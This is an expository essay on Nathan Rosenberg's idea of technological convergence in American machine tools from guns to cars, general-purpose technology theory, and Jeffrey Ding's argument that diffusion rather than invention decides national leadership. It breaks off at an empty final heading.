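# Rosenberg's technological convergence in machine tools as a model of AI diffusion

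## What did Rosenberg mean by technological convergence?

The American economic historian Nathan Rosenberg used the term "technological convergence" for the process by which industries with unrelated products come to use the same production methods and face the same technical problems. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, Rosenberg (1963) traced it through the American makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars. These firms had different customers, but all of them had to cut metal accurately and in quantity. A small industry of specialist machine builders emerged to serve them and carried techniques from one industry to the next. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has since used the case to argue that countries gain from a broadly useful technology by spreading it widely, and has extended the argument to artificial intelligence.

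### Machine tools and interchangeable parts

A machine tool is a power-driven machine that cuts or shapes metal, and manufacturers use it to make other machines and products. The reference entry *Machine Tools* compares it to an electric drill and the cutting tool it holds to the drill bit. *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910* (McDougall, 1966) separates cutting machines, such as lathes and milling machines, from forming machines, such as presses and hammers. Rosenberg's argument is mostly about cutting machines.

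These machines perform only a handful of operations. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, lists turning, milling, drilling and boring. Grinding is another. In turning, a lathe spins the workpiece against a cutter to produce a round part. In milling, the cutter spins and the workpiece moves past it, which leaves a flat or contoured surface. Drilling makes a hole and boring enlarges it. Grinding removes thin layers with an abrasive wheel and can finish steel too hard for an ordinary cutter.

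Interchangeable manufacture, also called the American system, means making parts so uniform that any of them fits any assembly without hand fitting. Under the older method, a worker filed each part until it matched its neighbours, so a part from one gun would not fit another. British engineers who toured American workshops in the 1850s thought the general engineering machinery there was inferior to England's, but they admired the special machines Americans had devised for single operations in almost every branch of industry.

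### Rosenberg's question

When Rosenberg wrote about machine tools, Robert Solow, Moses Abramovitz and others had recently estimated how much of the growth in American income per head came from larger supplies of capital and labour, and how much from technical change. They attributed far more of it to technical change. Rosenberg complained that few economists had studied how such change happens. He named Marx, Joseph Schumpeter and A. P. Usher as the main exceptions, and compared the state of the subject to "playing Hamlet without the Prince". The new estimates were only a partial remedy because they measured the consequences of innovation, as Rosenberg noted in a passage that appears in the 1976 reprint of *Technological change in the machine tool industry, 1840–1910*.

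Rosenberg criticized even Schumpeter. He thought Schumpeter's interest in heroic entrepreneurs had left economists too concerned with dramatic breakthroughs, and that they had neglected both the cumulative effect of small improvements and how fast and how far innovations spread. Machine tools were a good place to study both.

### How the argument runs

McDougall points out that an engine lathe of the period could perform only a few operations, but could perform them on parts for many different products. Whatever the part was for, the machine's designer also faced the same engineering problems of carrying power to the cutting edge, controlling the movement of the tool and workpiece, limiting friction, and finding a cutter that could withstand cutting the metal.

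Solving one of these problems tended to expose another. Engineers at the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company found that their cutters gave out long before the machines driving them reached full power, so they redesigned the cutters. Langlois (2017), in *Fission, Forking, and Fine Tuning*, suggests that Rosenberg's most significant addition to Adam Smith's account of the division of labour is perhaps this view of innovation as learning by doing and removing one bottleneck after another. This matters for convergence because the bottlenecks were much the same from one factory to another, so even an armoury and a bicycle works, which had no reason to share information about their products, looked for similar machines.

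At first many users built their own machinery or went to a general machine shop. Until about 1840, according to Rosenberg, the typical American machinery producer made a wide range of goods for a small area, because machinery cost so much to transport. As late as 1852 the locomotive builder Matthias Baldwin still advertised "All kinds of Machinery furnished to order". British visitors attributed this variety partly to a lack of enough demand to keep a large plant busy on one product. Railways then lowered freight costs and widened the market, and more producers began to specialize in a narrow range of machines.

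Economists call this splitting off of a production stage into specialised firms "vertical disintegration". Allyn Young argued in 1928 that as production grows, the industries making intermediate products multiply faster than the variety of consumer goods. George Stigler applied the idea to the individual firm in 1951, arguing that each firm has to carry out every stage itself while its industry is small, but that a large industry can support a specialist firm that performs one stage for all the others.

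Rosenberg accepted this. In Albuquerque's reading of the article (*Nathan Rosenberg*, 2017), Rosenberg introduced convergence because he thought this explanation was not enough to account for the historical importance of the machine tool makers. In the simplest version of Stigler's account, the specialist's market grows because one customer industry grows. With convergence, several modest industries can also together support a specialist that none of them could support alone.

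Suppose a new milling machine costs $100,000 to develop. After subtracting the cost of building each copy, the machine is worth $60,000 to gunmakers, $50,000 to sewing machine makers and $40,000 to bicycle makers. No single industry would pay to develop it, but a specialist selling to all three could collect up to $150,000 and make a profit.

In the example, all three buyers appear at once, but a tool builder of the 1850s could not count on orders from bicycle makers, who did not yet exist. Many of the early innovations came from gunmaking, where the government was both a major producer and a customer. Rosenberg compared its role to later public subsidies for research and development. Pooled demand therefore better explains how the specialists survived and grew than how the first machines came about.

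The builders also learned from selling to many industries. A firm that had solved a problem for one customer could reuse the solution for another with the same problem. For example, turret lathes designed to form bicycle hubs were later used to cut crankpins for locomotives. Albuquerque highlights Rosenberg's statement that "doing things successfully creates a capacity for doing other things". Smith had already noticed that many improvements came from machine makers once their work became "a peculiar trade", and Langlois places Rosenberg in that tradition.

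Machine tool builders also learned from their customers. Rosenberg quoted an engineer who observed in 1921 that car makers had both demanded stronger and more automatic machines and supplied a great variety of successful mechanisms for tool designers to borrow. The tool industry thus accumulated knowledge that every metalworking industry could use, so a new industry could benefit from earlier experiments without repeating them.

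### A very small industry

All this happened on a modest scale. McDougall examined the shipment books of Brown and Sharpe, a leading toolmaker in Providence, Rhode Island, and found that the firm took from 1861 to 1875 to ship its first thousand machine tools. It shipped 23,658 between September 1861 and June 1905, more than half of them from 1899 onward. The related trade in other metalworking machinery was also small. Rosenberg cited census figures for 1914 that put the output of its 277 plants at about $17.4 million.

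Rosenberg thought the machine tool industry's size was a poor guide to its importance. The value of its sales measures what customers paid for the machines, but not what the machines allowed them to make, or to make more cheaply. It also leaves out the knowledge that later customers got without paying for its discovery. The economist Carlsson, writing about a much later period, called the industry "tiny but crucial" and estimated that about half of manufacturing industries depended on its machines.

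McDougall's figures still pose a problem for Rosenberg's account. They led McDougall to conclude that light production tools became quantitatively important only after the main period of American industrialisation, and that a distinct machine tool industry, made up of firms whose main product was machine tools, emerged only towards 1900. Until 1885, even Brown and Sharpe earned more from making sewing machines than from selling tools. McDougall had records from only a handful of firms and could not measure the special-order tools made in Philadelphia, so the totals may understate the trade. Even so, vertical disintegration was slower and less complete than a quick reading of Rosenberg suggests.

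This weakens the claim about specialisation more than the claim about knowledge. A company that made sewing machines and also sold machine tools was well placed to move a technique between the two, whatever its main business. Its customers were also as varied as Rosenberg's argument requires. Brown and Sharpe's books record sales to makers of rifles, sewing machines, scientific instruments, electrical equipment, bicycles and cars.

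### A word with two meanings

"Convergence" has since acquired another meaning. Sick and Bröring (2022), in *Exploring the research landscape of convergence from a TIM perspective*, a review of research in technology and innovation management, credit Rosenberg with first using the concept in a managerial context, but they describe a different process. Researchers in scientific fields that once had little to do with each other begin to cite one another, the fields' technologies overlap, their markets merge, and finally a new industry segment appears. Information technology, consumer electronics and telecommunications are the standard example.

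In the industries Rosenberg studied, the work on the factory floor converged, but the products did not. Buyers still treated bicycles and sewing machines as separate goods. Later writers often confuse this convergence in production with the convergence of products, partly because both involve moving knowledge across industry boundaries. At a 2016 conference session on Rosenberg's legacy, which Teece edited as *Roundtable discussion Nathan Rosenberg Memorial Issue*, the economist Ove Granstrand grouped Rosenberg's concept with "technological confluence" and "technology fusion", and said that Rosenberg's concept had led to studies of general-purpose technologies. At the same session Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, recalled learning from Rosenberg's work on machine tools "in a way which I couldn't reduce to a nice formula".

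### What the theory of general-purpose technologies added

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out a theory of general-purpose technologies in their 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?*. Until then, most formal growth models had represented technology as a single number, according to Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. The new theory gave technology a structure. Bresnahan's *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (2012) defines a general-purpose technology as one that is widely used, can keep improving, and enables complementary innovation in application sectors. An application sector is an industry that uses the technology and must adapt its own products and processes to it.

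The 1995 model has one upstream sector, which supplies the technology, and many application sectors downstream. The upstream firm chooses the technology's quality, z. Each application sector a chooses how much effort, Tₐ, to put into innovation of its own. If Vₐ(z, Tₐ) is the value that sector a gets from the two together, the central assumption is that

∂²Vₐ / ∂z ∂Tₐ > 0.

A better technology raises the return on innovation in an application sector, and more innovation in that sector raises the value of improving the technology. The upstream firm and the sector each bear the full cost of their own effort but collect only part of the gain, so each invests less than would be best for the two jointly. When one invests less, the other has less reason to invest. Application sectors also affect one another. When one innovates, it enlarges the market for the technology, the upstream firm responds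 by improving the technology, and every other sector benefits.

Suppose now that the builder of the hypothetical milling machine can collect only 60 per cent of what the machine is worth to customers. Revenue falls from $150,000 to $90,000, which does not cover the $100,000 development cost. Suppose also that sewing machine makers could raise their benefit from the machine from $50,000 to $80,000 by spending $20,000 to redesign their parts. They would keep only 40 per cent of the extra $30,000, or $12,000, so they would not redesign the parts once the machine was on sale. If they did, the builder would collect $108,000, enough to cover development. Neither investment is made, although together they would cost $120,000 and produce $180,000 in benefits.

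In the 2012 chapter Bresnahan turned to a further obstacle, which is that an inventor in one industry may not know of a complementary invention in another. Let V(A) be the return on invention A by itself and r the cost of inventing it. Let V(A,B) be the extra value from combining it with invention B, s the share of that value that would go to A's inventor, and k the probability that the inventor finds a suitable B. The expected gain from inventing A is then

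V(A) − r + s · k · V(A,B).

When k is close to zero, the last term almost vanishes, however valuable the combination would be. Putting an invention on the market raises k because other people can then see it and think of uses. Bresnahan's historical cases come from computing, but the formula also clarifies what Rosenberg's tool builders did. A firm with customers in several industries was more likely to spot a second use for a machine than any one of those customers was.

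Economists still disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues treat the distinction as one of degree, while the economic historian Alexander Field doubts that general-purpose technologies are meaningfully distinct from important innovations in general. Rosenberg's mechanism requires industries with shared problems and suppliers in a position to notice them, so it does not depend on how this disagreement is resolved.

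Rosenberg's 1963 article already contained most of the elements of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 theory: a technology used across many industries, a long run of improvements to it, and gains that depended on changes by both builder and user. Albuquerque credits the article with a pioneering discussion of complementarity between technologies, and notes that Rosenberg's later work linked it to general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg added an analysis of incentives and concluded that both builders and users will tend to invest too little. Rosenberg had described a case in which the two groups improved each other's work, but had not modelled the conditions under which they would fail to do so.

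## How did machining techniques spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars?

In 1820 American workshops had almost no machine tools, and machinists in Philadelphia did not yet know of the engine lathe. By 1930 metalworking firms used about 1,050,000 machine tools, including 300,000 lathes. *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson 2010) traces this growth through patents and company records. Several of the most important designs began as solutions to a problem in one workshop, often one that made guns or sewing machines.

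### Guns and sewing machines

The milling machine came out of gunmaking. A gun's firing mechanism contains small metal parts with flat and curved faces. Workers had shaped these parts with files, and milling machines took over much of that work. Arms makers were beginning to develop the machine around 1820. By 1880 milling machines made up 25 to 30 per cent of all machines in some arms plants, according to a census report that Rosenberg cites.

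Gunmakers also needed large numbers of screws and pins. Each one takes several cuts with different tools, and on an ordinary lathe the operator has to stop and change the tool between cuts. A turret lathe has a revolving head that holds several tools and brings each to the work in turn. The machinist Frederick Howe developed turret lathes at the Robbins and Lawrence armoury in Vermont. During the Civil War he ran the Providence Tool Company's armoury, which made Springfield rifles, and asked Joseph Brown of Brown and Sharpe to build turret lathes for it. Brown and Sharpe had a contract to make the Willcox and Gibbs sewing machine and wanted the same lathes for that work. Brown added a turret that revolved by itself, and later a mechanism that fed in the metal rod without stopping the machine. The improved lathe went into rifle and sewing machine production at about the same time.

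Howe brought Brown another problem, which was that workers were still making twist drills by hand. These drills have spiral grooves that carry metal chips out of the hole. Brown solved the problem in 1861–62 with the universal milling machine, which could turn the workpiece as it moved past the cutter and so cut a spiral. The machine could also do many other jobs, which made it especially useful in toolrooms, where factories make and repair their own tools. The Providence Tool Company received the first one in 1862. By the middle of the decade two large Philadelphia machine builders, Sellers and Bement, had each bought universal milling machines, and Brown and Sharpe's 1868 catalogue listed 68 testimonials and references.

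Precision grinding grew out of sewing machine work. The moving parts of a sewing machine rub against each other at speed, so manufacturers hardened the steel to make it last. Hardening can distort a part, which then has to be ground to its final shape. In the mid-1870s Henry Leland, who headed Brown and Sharpe's sewing machine department, convinced Brown that a machine that could grind both straight and tapered work would have a wide market. Brown designed the universal grinding machine, and Leland made it heavier and more rigid. The company used the machine and also sold it, as it did with Brown's other major inventions.

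Sewing machine makers also needed techniques that had little to do with metal cutting. They used much more cast iron than gunmakers did, and their industry made important improvements in foundry work. Experience from the arms trade helped here too. Around 1873 Albert Eames, a foundry foreman at the Wheeler and Wilson Sewing Machine Company who had earlier worked in firearms, introduced a moulding press that hardware makers also adopted.

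### Bicycles and cars

Bicycle making sometimes began inside sewing machine factories. Albert Pope produced his first Columbia bicycle in 1878 in a corner of the Weed Sewing Machine Company's plant in Hartford, Connecticut. In England, the Coventry Sewing Machine Company had made a similar move in the late 1860s. Other sewing machine firms followed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Pedalling Through Time with Davis Sewing Machine Co* (2022) describes the 1896 bicycle catalogue of an Ohio firm that had by then made machinery for more than 25 years.

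Some of the earliest bicycles reportedly weighed over a hundred pounds, and the rider had to supply all the power, so manufacturers had strong reasons to reduce weight and friction. Ball bearings reduced friction but were difficult to make. The balls had to be almost perfectly round and identical in diameter, the rings they ran in had to be equally accurate, and all these parts had to be hard. Robert Woodbury, the machine tool historian Rosenberg relied on for much of the technical detail, concluded that only grinding could meet all these requirements. Bicycle makers therefore needed a process that Brown and Sharpe had already developed for sewing machine parts.

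Wheel hubs posed a different problem because a factory might make tens of thousands of bicycles, each with two hubs. Locomotive builders later used the same hub lathes to make crankpins, the pins that connect a locomotive's rods to its wheels. The usual sequence of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars leaves out transfers like this one, in which an industry borrowed from another that was decades younger.

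Cars required heavier grinding. A crankshaft turns the pistons' up-and-down motion into rotation, and several of its bearing surfaces lie off its central axis, which makes them hard to finish accurately. Charles Norton had developed Brown and Sharpe's line of grinding machines before joining Leland in a Detroit partnership to build heavier ones. Norton later became president of the Norton Grinding Company, and Leland became president of Cadillac. Thomson, citing a history of the car industry, reports that Norton's crankshaft grinder did in 15 minutes what had taken skilled workers five hours by hand. Because the comparison is with handwork, it does not show how much Norton improved on earlier grinding machines.

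By 1905 many firms that had made only bicycles in 1900 were mainly making cars. After 1900 the car industry became the machine tool builders' largest customer and took 25 to 30 per cent of their output. Brown and Sharpe's order books show a rather different pattern of sales. McDougall sorted the company's shipments by the buyer's main product, and the table shows how many machines went to each of five groups of buyers.

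| Buyer's industry | 1885–89 | 1890–94 | 1895–99 | 1900–04 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sewing and shoe machines | 88 | 93 | 140 | 253 |
| Bicycles | 27 | 32 | 267 | 78 |
| Cars | 0 | 0 | 55 | 268 |
| Electrical equipment | 49 | 157 | 538 | 797 |
| Calculators and cash registers | 13 | 101 | 183 | 716 |

Bicycle and car makers bought 727 machines over these twenty years, fewer than makers of calculators and cash registers and less than half as many as makers of electrical equipment. The figures are incomplete, because McDougall could not identify the final user of about 38 per cent of the machines Brown and Sharpe shipped up to 1904. The company also specialized in light tools, while car makers increasingly wanted heavy ones. Even so, Brown and Sharpe's techniques spread to many industries at once, including bicycles and cars.

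### How the knowledge travelled

A buyer of a machine tool got a working solution to a production problem, but often needed help using it. Brown and Sharpe sent workers to set up machines, make the tools for them and train the customer's staff. American catalogues also helped, and in 1900 an English observer remarked that any builder who wanted to could make the machine from their drawings and details.

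Some builders copied their competitors' designs. Brown and Sharpe complained that a Danish firm had copied both its milling machine and the text of its advertisement. Toolmakers also bought from one another, because few of them made every kind of machine they needed. In 1902 Brown and Sharpe sold 118 machines to 41 other American machine tool firms, about 8 per cent of its domestic sales. Such sales could also spread designs between competitors.

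Selling machine tools abroad took even more teaching. Mazzoleni, in *The Role of Sales Agents in the Diffusion of U.S. Machine Tool*, found that the most successful European agents knew American production methods well, often because they had worked with them. Many kept machines in stock, demonstrated them to buyers and supervised their installation. The Berlin firm of Ludwig Loewe, which made its own machine tools and later also represented American firms, built an annex that copied an ordinary factory workshop. There it could test a whole production line, ask the customer for changes and train the people who would install it.

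Knowledge also moved from customers to builders, as when Howe told Brown about the drills. In 1899 Brown and Sharpe corresponded with General Electric about how electric motors could handle changes in a machine tool's speed and direction. General Electric then fitted motors to individual milling and grinding machines.

Serving customers this closely made it hard for machine tool makers to turn out identical products themselves, though they helped other industries do so. *Product Design Choices in American Capital Goods Industries, 1850-1925*, a study by the historian John K. Brown, found that buyers of machine tools, locomotives and stationary steam engines had so much influence over design that the makers could not fully standardize their products.

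Workers who changed employers took with them skills that a drawing could not fully convey. Thomson traced the careers of 29 leading managers and workers from two pre-war arms makers, Colt and Robbins & Lawrence. All but Samuel Colt and his successor, Elisha Root, found work with other firms. Ten went to other gunmakers, and another ten formed or joined machine tool firms that specialized in equipment for mass production. Before they founded the toolmaker Pratt & Whitney, for example, Francis Pratt and Amos Whitney were inside contractors at Colt, meaning they ran part of the production in its factory.

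Christopher Spencer's career connected several industries. After leaving Colt, he invented a silk-winding machine and then designed a repeating rifle used in the Civil War. He later built a turret lathe to make sewing machine bobbins and realized that its principle could be used much more widely. That principle became the basis of the automatic turret lathe.

The movement of skilled workers between industries depended on employers and governments letting them leave. At the French armoury of Saint-Étienne, managers limited how much of the production process each worker could learn, and very long contracts kept workers from using their knowledge elsewhere. Mazzoleni contrasts this with the United States, where armoury methods passed into other industries with few restrictions.

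### Thomson's patents and company records

Individual careers cannot establish how common such transfers were, so Thomson assembled 773 patents for metalworking lathes issued to American residents. The set covers every year from 1836 to 1865 and the first two years of each later decade up to 1921. Thomson used city directories, biographies, trade journals and other records to find out whether each inventor's firm sold machine tools or used lathes to make something else.

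Lathe patents rose from fewer than one a year in the decade after 1836 to more than 90 a year around 1920. The number of machinists grew from about 34,000 in 1850 to 479,000 in 1910, and most of the inventors whose occupation Thomson could identify were machinists, engineers or other technical workers. Machine tool firms received 26 per cent of the patents with a known use in 1846–65, 46 per cent in 1870–81, 66 per cent in 1890–1901 and 69 per cent in 1910–21. Lathe invention thus shifted towards specialist firms, as one would expect from Rosenberg's account, but even in the last period nearly a third of these patents belonged to firms that used lathes to make their own products.

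"Known use" here means only that the inventor had a connection with a firm that could have used the lathe, and Thomson could establish this for little more than half of the patents. The patent record also has a large gap in the early years, because nobody patented the original milling machine or turret lathe. Patents are therefore better evidence of who improved machine tools after the Civil War than of how the first techniques spread beyond the armouries.

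Between 1900 and 1921, Ohio, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Connecticut had 22 per cent of the country's machinists and 59 per cent of its machine tool workers, and they received 44 per cent of the lathe patents. If using machines had been enough to produce inventions, these states' share of patents should have been closer to their share of machinists. Thomson infers that people also learned from making machine tools and from being near others who made them. The correlation cannot prove this, since inventive people may have moved to where toolmakers already were.

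According to its records, Brown and Sharpe shipped an average of 54 machines a year in the 1860s, 78 in the 1870s, 288 in the 1880s and 904 in the 1890s. Foreign buyers took up to 45 per cent of the machines in the late 1890s, so total shipments grew faster than sales to American factories.

Thomson also identified 106 prominent people who had worked for Brown and Sharpe. Almost 70 per cent of them left, and Thomson traced workers to 91 other firms, including about two dozen machine tool makers. Of those who left, 38 per cent founded firms, and nearly all the rest took executive or sales positions. Eleven went into the car and tractor industries. The group doesn't represent the ordinary workforce, because many of the names came from a list of 80 that the company drew up for a company history, which was more likely to include people who had done well elsewhere. The figures show how widely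 successful employees spread the firm's methods, but are weak evidence of how often its machinists changed jobs.

Workers who left Brown and Sharpe received 706 patents during and after their time there, and the company used only about a tenth of them. It had paid for much of their training, but other firms received most of the later inventions. This resembles the incentive problem in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, and Brown and Sharpe complained about competitors who hired its workers away. But the company also benefited when former employees became customers. In 1902 it sold 91 machines to 22 American companies that its former workers had joined, about 8 per cent of its domestic sales.

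Brown and Sharpe was also an unusual firm, and it made less than 3 per cent of the country's machine tools in 1900. Thomson's other cases include important advances from outside the machine tool industry. Frederick Taylor's work at Bethlehem Steel led to cutting tools that could make heavier cuts at double the speed, and General Electric led the effort to drive machine tools with electric motors. Toolmakers then had to redesign their machines to take full advantage of the faster cutting tools. They were good at spreading and adapting new techniques, but they did not originate all of them.

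### How fast and how complete was the spread?

A machine could pass from one industry to another within a few years, but interchangeable manufacture took much longer because it also required gauges to check each part, fixtures to hold the work in the same position, and managers who insisted on using them. Trebat argues in *Technological Advance and the “Military-Industrial Complex” in Early America* that the army paid for decades of improvement before consumer markets were large enough for makers of durable goods to adopt armoury methods more fully. Brand writes in *Maintenance* that it took more than a century to achieve the truly interchangeable parts of Ford's Model T.

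David Hounshell's history *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984) did most to show that armoury methods spread slowly and unevenly. Some sewing machine makers, including Wheeler and Wilson, adopted them in the 1850s. Singer, which became the largest, relied on general-purpose machines and skilled fitters. It bought more specialized machinery from the 1860s onward, but its workers were still filing parts to fit in the 1880s, when the company was making about half a million sewing machines a year. Hounshell found matching serial numbers stamped on the parts of surviving Singer machines. These numbers let workers keep together parts they had fitted to one another, which would have been unnecessary if the parts had been interchangeable.

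Singer's success does not fit well with the idea that better machining quickly gives a firm a decisive advantage. The company sold huge numbers of sewing machines without fully interchangeable parts, helped by its strong sales organisation and well-known name. As output grew, hand fitting became a greater burden because Singer needed more skilled fitters. This gave it a reason to change eventually, but little reason to hurry while its existing methods were profitable.

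Hounshell's evidence on bicycles raises a different difficulty. Pope's factory followed New England armoury practice and machined parts from forgings, which are pieces of metal hammered or pressed into a rough shape while hot. Western Wheel Works in Chicago instead pressed many parts from sheet steel. Assembly Magazine describes it as the first American company to assemble bicycles from stamped metal parts and credits it with pioneering electric resistance welding, which uses a current to join pieces of metal. A few strokes of a press could form the bracket that holds the pedal crank, whereas Pope's methods required workers to bore and thread the bracket. The two methods were used at the same time, and *The Modern Bicycle and Its Accessories*, an early handbook, covers both forgings and stampings in its chapter on frames.

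Stamping parts from sheet metal reduced the amount of metal that bicycle makers had to cut, so they did not simply copy the gunmakers' methods. They still needed machine tools to make accurate hubs and bearings, and toolmakers needed machine tools to cut the hardened dies that shaped the sheet metal.

Hounshell accepted that the industries were connected. Material Intelligence's *Guns, bikes, and steel* notes that he called the bicycle a "transitional technology" between the armoury firms and the mass production of cars. Car makers drew on the bicycle industry's two traditions, precision machining from New England and sheet-metal stamping from the Midwest. Ford combined them with far more rigorous control over the whole factory.

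## How does Jeffrey Ding use the case to explain which countries lead?

Ding uses Rosenberg's history of how techniques moved between American industries to explain how the United States overtook Britain in productivity. In his 2021 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding argued that interchangeable manufacture spread through more industries in the United States than in rival countries because the United States trained a larger pool of ordinary mechanical engineers. He published the theory in 2024 as a journal article and as a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

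### Two explanations of economic leadership

Many scholars of international relations explain economic leadership through leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries such as cotton textiles in the late 18th century or chemicals in the late 19th. They argue that the country that makes the main inventions has few competitors at first, so it earns monopoly profits and pulls ahead while the industry is growing fastest. On this view, Germany rose before 1914 largely because it dominated industries such as synthetic dyes.

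Ding starts from the theory of general-purpose technologies. Such a technology does little for the whole economy when it is new, because the industries that could use it take decades to adapt. By then other countries know about the invention too, so a country gains its advantage by using the technology in more industries than its rivals do.

| | Leading sectors | Diffusion of a general-purpose technology |
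|---|---|---|
| When the gains are largest | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| Source of national advantage | Dominating invention in a new industry | Adopting the technology faster and more widely |
| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries | Across many industries |
| Institutions needed | Advanced science and research laboratories | Broad engineering training and common standards |

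The last row follows from the number of places where the work has to happen. A dye company might lead the world with a few dozen excellent chemists in one laboratory. But suppose a milling machine could be useful in 40 industries, each with 50 factories, and every factory needs an engineer to redesign its parts and adapt the machine to them. The country then needs 2,000 competent engineers, and a handful of brilliant ones could not replace them.

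Ding calls the institutions that widen this pool "skill infrastructure", which includes schools, training programmes and the bodies that set technical standards. If every firm cuts its screws to a different thread, an engineer has trouble reusing one factory's solution in another. A standard thread helps every firm, but no single firm gains enough to pay for creating it, so engineering associations do it.

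### The test on 1870 to 1914

The United States already had the largest total output in 1870, so Ding measured leadership by productivity. American output per worker rose from about 90 per cent of the British level around 1870 to 118 per cent around 1910. Germany's rose from 60 per cent to about 75 per cent, which is why Ding treats the United States rather than Germany as the country whose rise needs explaining.

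Total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it, gives a less clear result. The United States was still at little more than 90 per cent of the British level around 1910, and the figures show it ahead, by almost 10 per cent, only in 1919–20. Ding acknowledges this and warns that the estimates of capital are unreliable. If those estimates are roughly right, American workers produced more before the war largely because they had more equipment, and the country did not yet use its resources more efficiently than Britain.

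Ding's first test concerns timing. The American lead in income per head opened around 1900, so a technology that caused it must have been in wide use by then. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and 55 per cent in 1919. At first many factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, a practice that became common only in the 1920s. American chemical production was also small, worth less than a third of tobacco production in 1905, and the country had only 8,000 cars in 1900.

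Machine tools were much further along. Toolmakers had been selling turret lathes and universal milling machines for decades, and industries were still adopting the methods that went with them. The harvester maker McCormick, for example, did not fully adopt interchangeable manufacture until the early 1880s. McDougall's shipment figures fit Rosenberg's account poorly but fit Ding's timing better, because Brown and Sharpe's shipments rose most steeply in the 1890s.

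Of the leading sectors, steel fits the timing best. The United States and Germany had both passed Britain in tonnage by the early 1890s, but neither had a monopoly on the technology. In 1890 Britain made about four times as much open-hearth steel as Germany, which specialised in a cheaper grade and sold some of it to British firms for further processing.

Ding's second test is whether a country gained its advantage by inventing or by adopting. He took a list of major innovations from 1850 to 1914 that other scholars had used to support the leading-sector view, and kept only the 29 in chemicals, electricity, motor vehicles and steel. American firms were first with 6 of them. In electric power, the United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central stations between 1882 and 1884, but by 1900 the United States had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as Germany,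 its closest competitor. The United States also did not depend on selling inventions abroad. Foreign trade supplied 8 per cent of its national income in 1913, compared with 26 per cent in Britain.

British machine tools were often better than American ones, but American factories used more machinery. They used more than twice as much horsepower per hour worked as British factories in 1907 and German factories in 1909. Horsepower is only a rough guide to machine tool use, because it includes the power that drives looms and rolling mills and doesn't show whether a factory made interchangeable parts. The earliest direct comparison with Germany is from 1930, when German manufacturers had about 10 per cent fewer machine tools per employee than American ones. The gap was much wider for some tools used in mass production, reaching 80 per cent for broaching machines, which push or pull a toothed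 cutter through a part to shape it in one pass.

For the third test, on how widely productivity grew, Ding used estimates by the economic historian Gerben Bakker and colleagues. They found that the "great inventions", a group of industries that roughly matches the leading sectors, accounted for 29 per cent of the growth in American total factor productivity from 1899 to 1909, and the rest of the economy for 71 per cent. From 1899 to 1941, productivity grew by at least 1 per cent a year in 33 of 38 sectors.

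Ding recognises that growth could have been widespread for reasons unrelated to machine tools, but offers evidence that the two were connected. In 1867 Brown and Sharpe sold its universal milling machine to 31 other toolmakers and to 27 firms whose products ranged from ammunition to jewellery. Among Thomson's lathe patents, the share for generic designs rose from a third up to 1865 to 60 per cent after 1900.

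This evidence shows that many metalworking industries shared the same tools, but those industries were a minority of manufacturing, which produced less than a quarter of national income. Construction and wholesale and retail trade contributed more to productivity growth in the first two decades of the century than the leading sectors did, and they had little direct use for machine tools. The breadth of growth is therefore good evidence against the leading-sector explanation, but much weaker evidence that machine tools were responsible.

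### Engineers, schools and standards

Ding keeps Rosenberg's view of the machine tool industry as a pool of skills that other industries could draw on, and adds an explanation of why the American pool was larger. National rivalry and schooling were not Rosenberg's subjects.

In 1862 Congress passed the Morrill Act, which supported colleges teaching agriculture and the mechanical arts. The United States had 6 engineering schools that year and 126 in 1917. In 1900 it had 4,459 mechanical engineering students, while Britain had about 2,600 students in all full-time higher technical education. By 1906 the United States had 14,130 engineering students across all fields, about ten times as many as Britain. British engineers still learned mainly through apprenticeships, which they were proud of.

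Between 1870 and 1929, years of education per worker rose by similar factors in Britain (2.2) and the United States (2.3), so a general advantage in schooling would not explain the difference. An advantage in science would not explain it either, because the United States trailed Britain and Germany. German universities produced about two-thirds of the world's chemical research in 1890, but German technical training was more theoretical than American training. Germany's machine industry also had no national standards movement until after the First World War began. American engineers had founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1880 and a national section of the international association for testing materials in 1898, and both promoted common standards.

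The best statistical evidence that Ding cites comes from William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo, who counted engineers in American counties in 1880. Counties with more engineers per person were more industrialised decades later, and the effect on income was stronger than the effect on patents. This suggests that engineers contributed more by applying technology than by inventing it. But the study compares American counties with each other, so it cannot show why the United States outpaced Britain.

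Ding finds a similar pattern in two other periods. British cotton production surged after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, but textiles accounted for only a small part of the later gains in productivity and income per head, according to the summary in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), the IMF's review of the book. Ding gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery, which mechanics' institutes supported with evening lectures. In the late 20th century, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, so the leading-sector theory predicts that Japan would overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to the wider use of computers across the American economy and the growth of computer science degrees.

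### Were machine tools a general-purpose technology?

In 1998 Richard Lipsey and two co-authors classed the 19th-century machine tool industry as a "near" general-purpose technology, because machine tools were used only in manufacturing. Ding replies that their effects extended beyond manufacturing. Machine tools helped manufacturers build the mechanical reapers that transformed farming, and railways benefited from better metalworking.

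In this reply, the uses of the products count as uses of the tools. By the same reasoning, almost any equipment in a reaper factory could qualify as a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues, including Lipsey, also require that such a technology have no close substitutes in most of its applications. Hand fitting at Singer was such a substitute for decades. But they accept that a general-purpose technology can have a single generic function if it is useful across much of the economy.

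Whether machine tools count as a general-purpose technology matters to Ding's theory. If they fall just short, the American case still supports the claim that spreading a useful technology widely can matter more than inventing it, but it gives less support to the claim that general-purpose technologies in particular decide which country leads.

### Did the schools come first?

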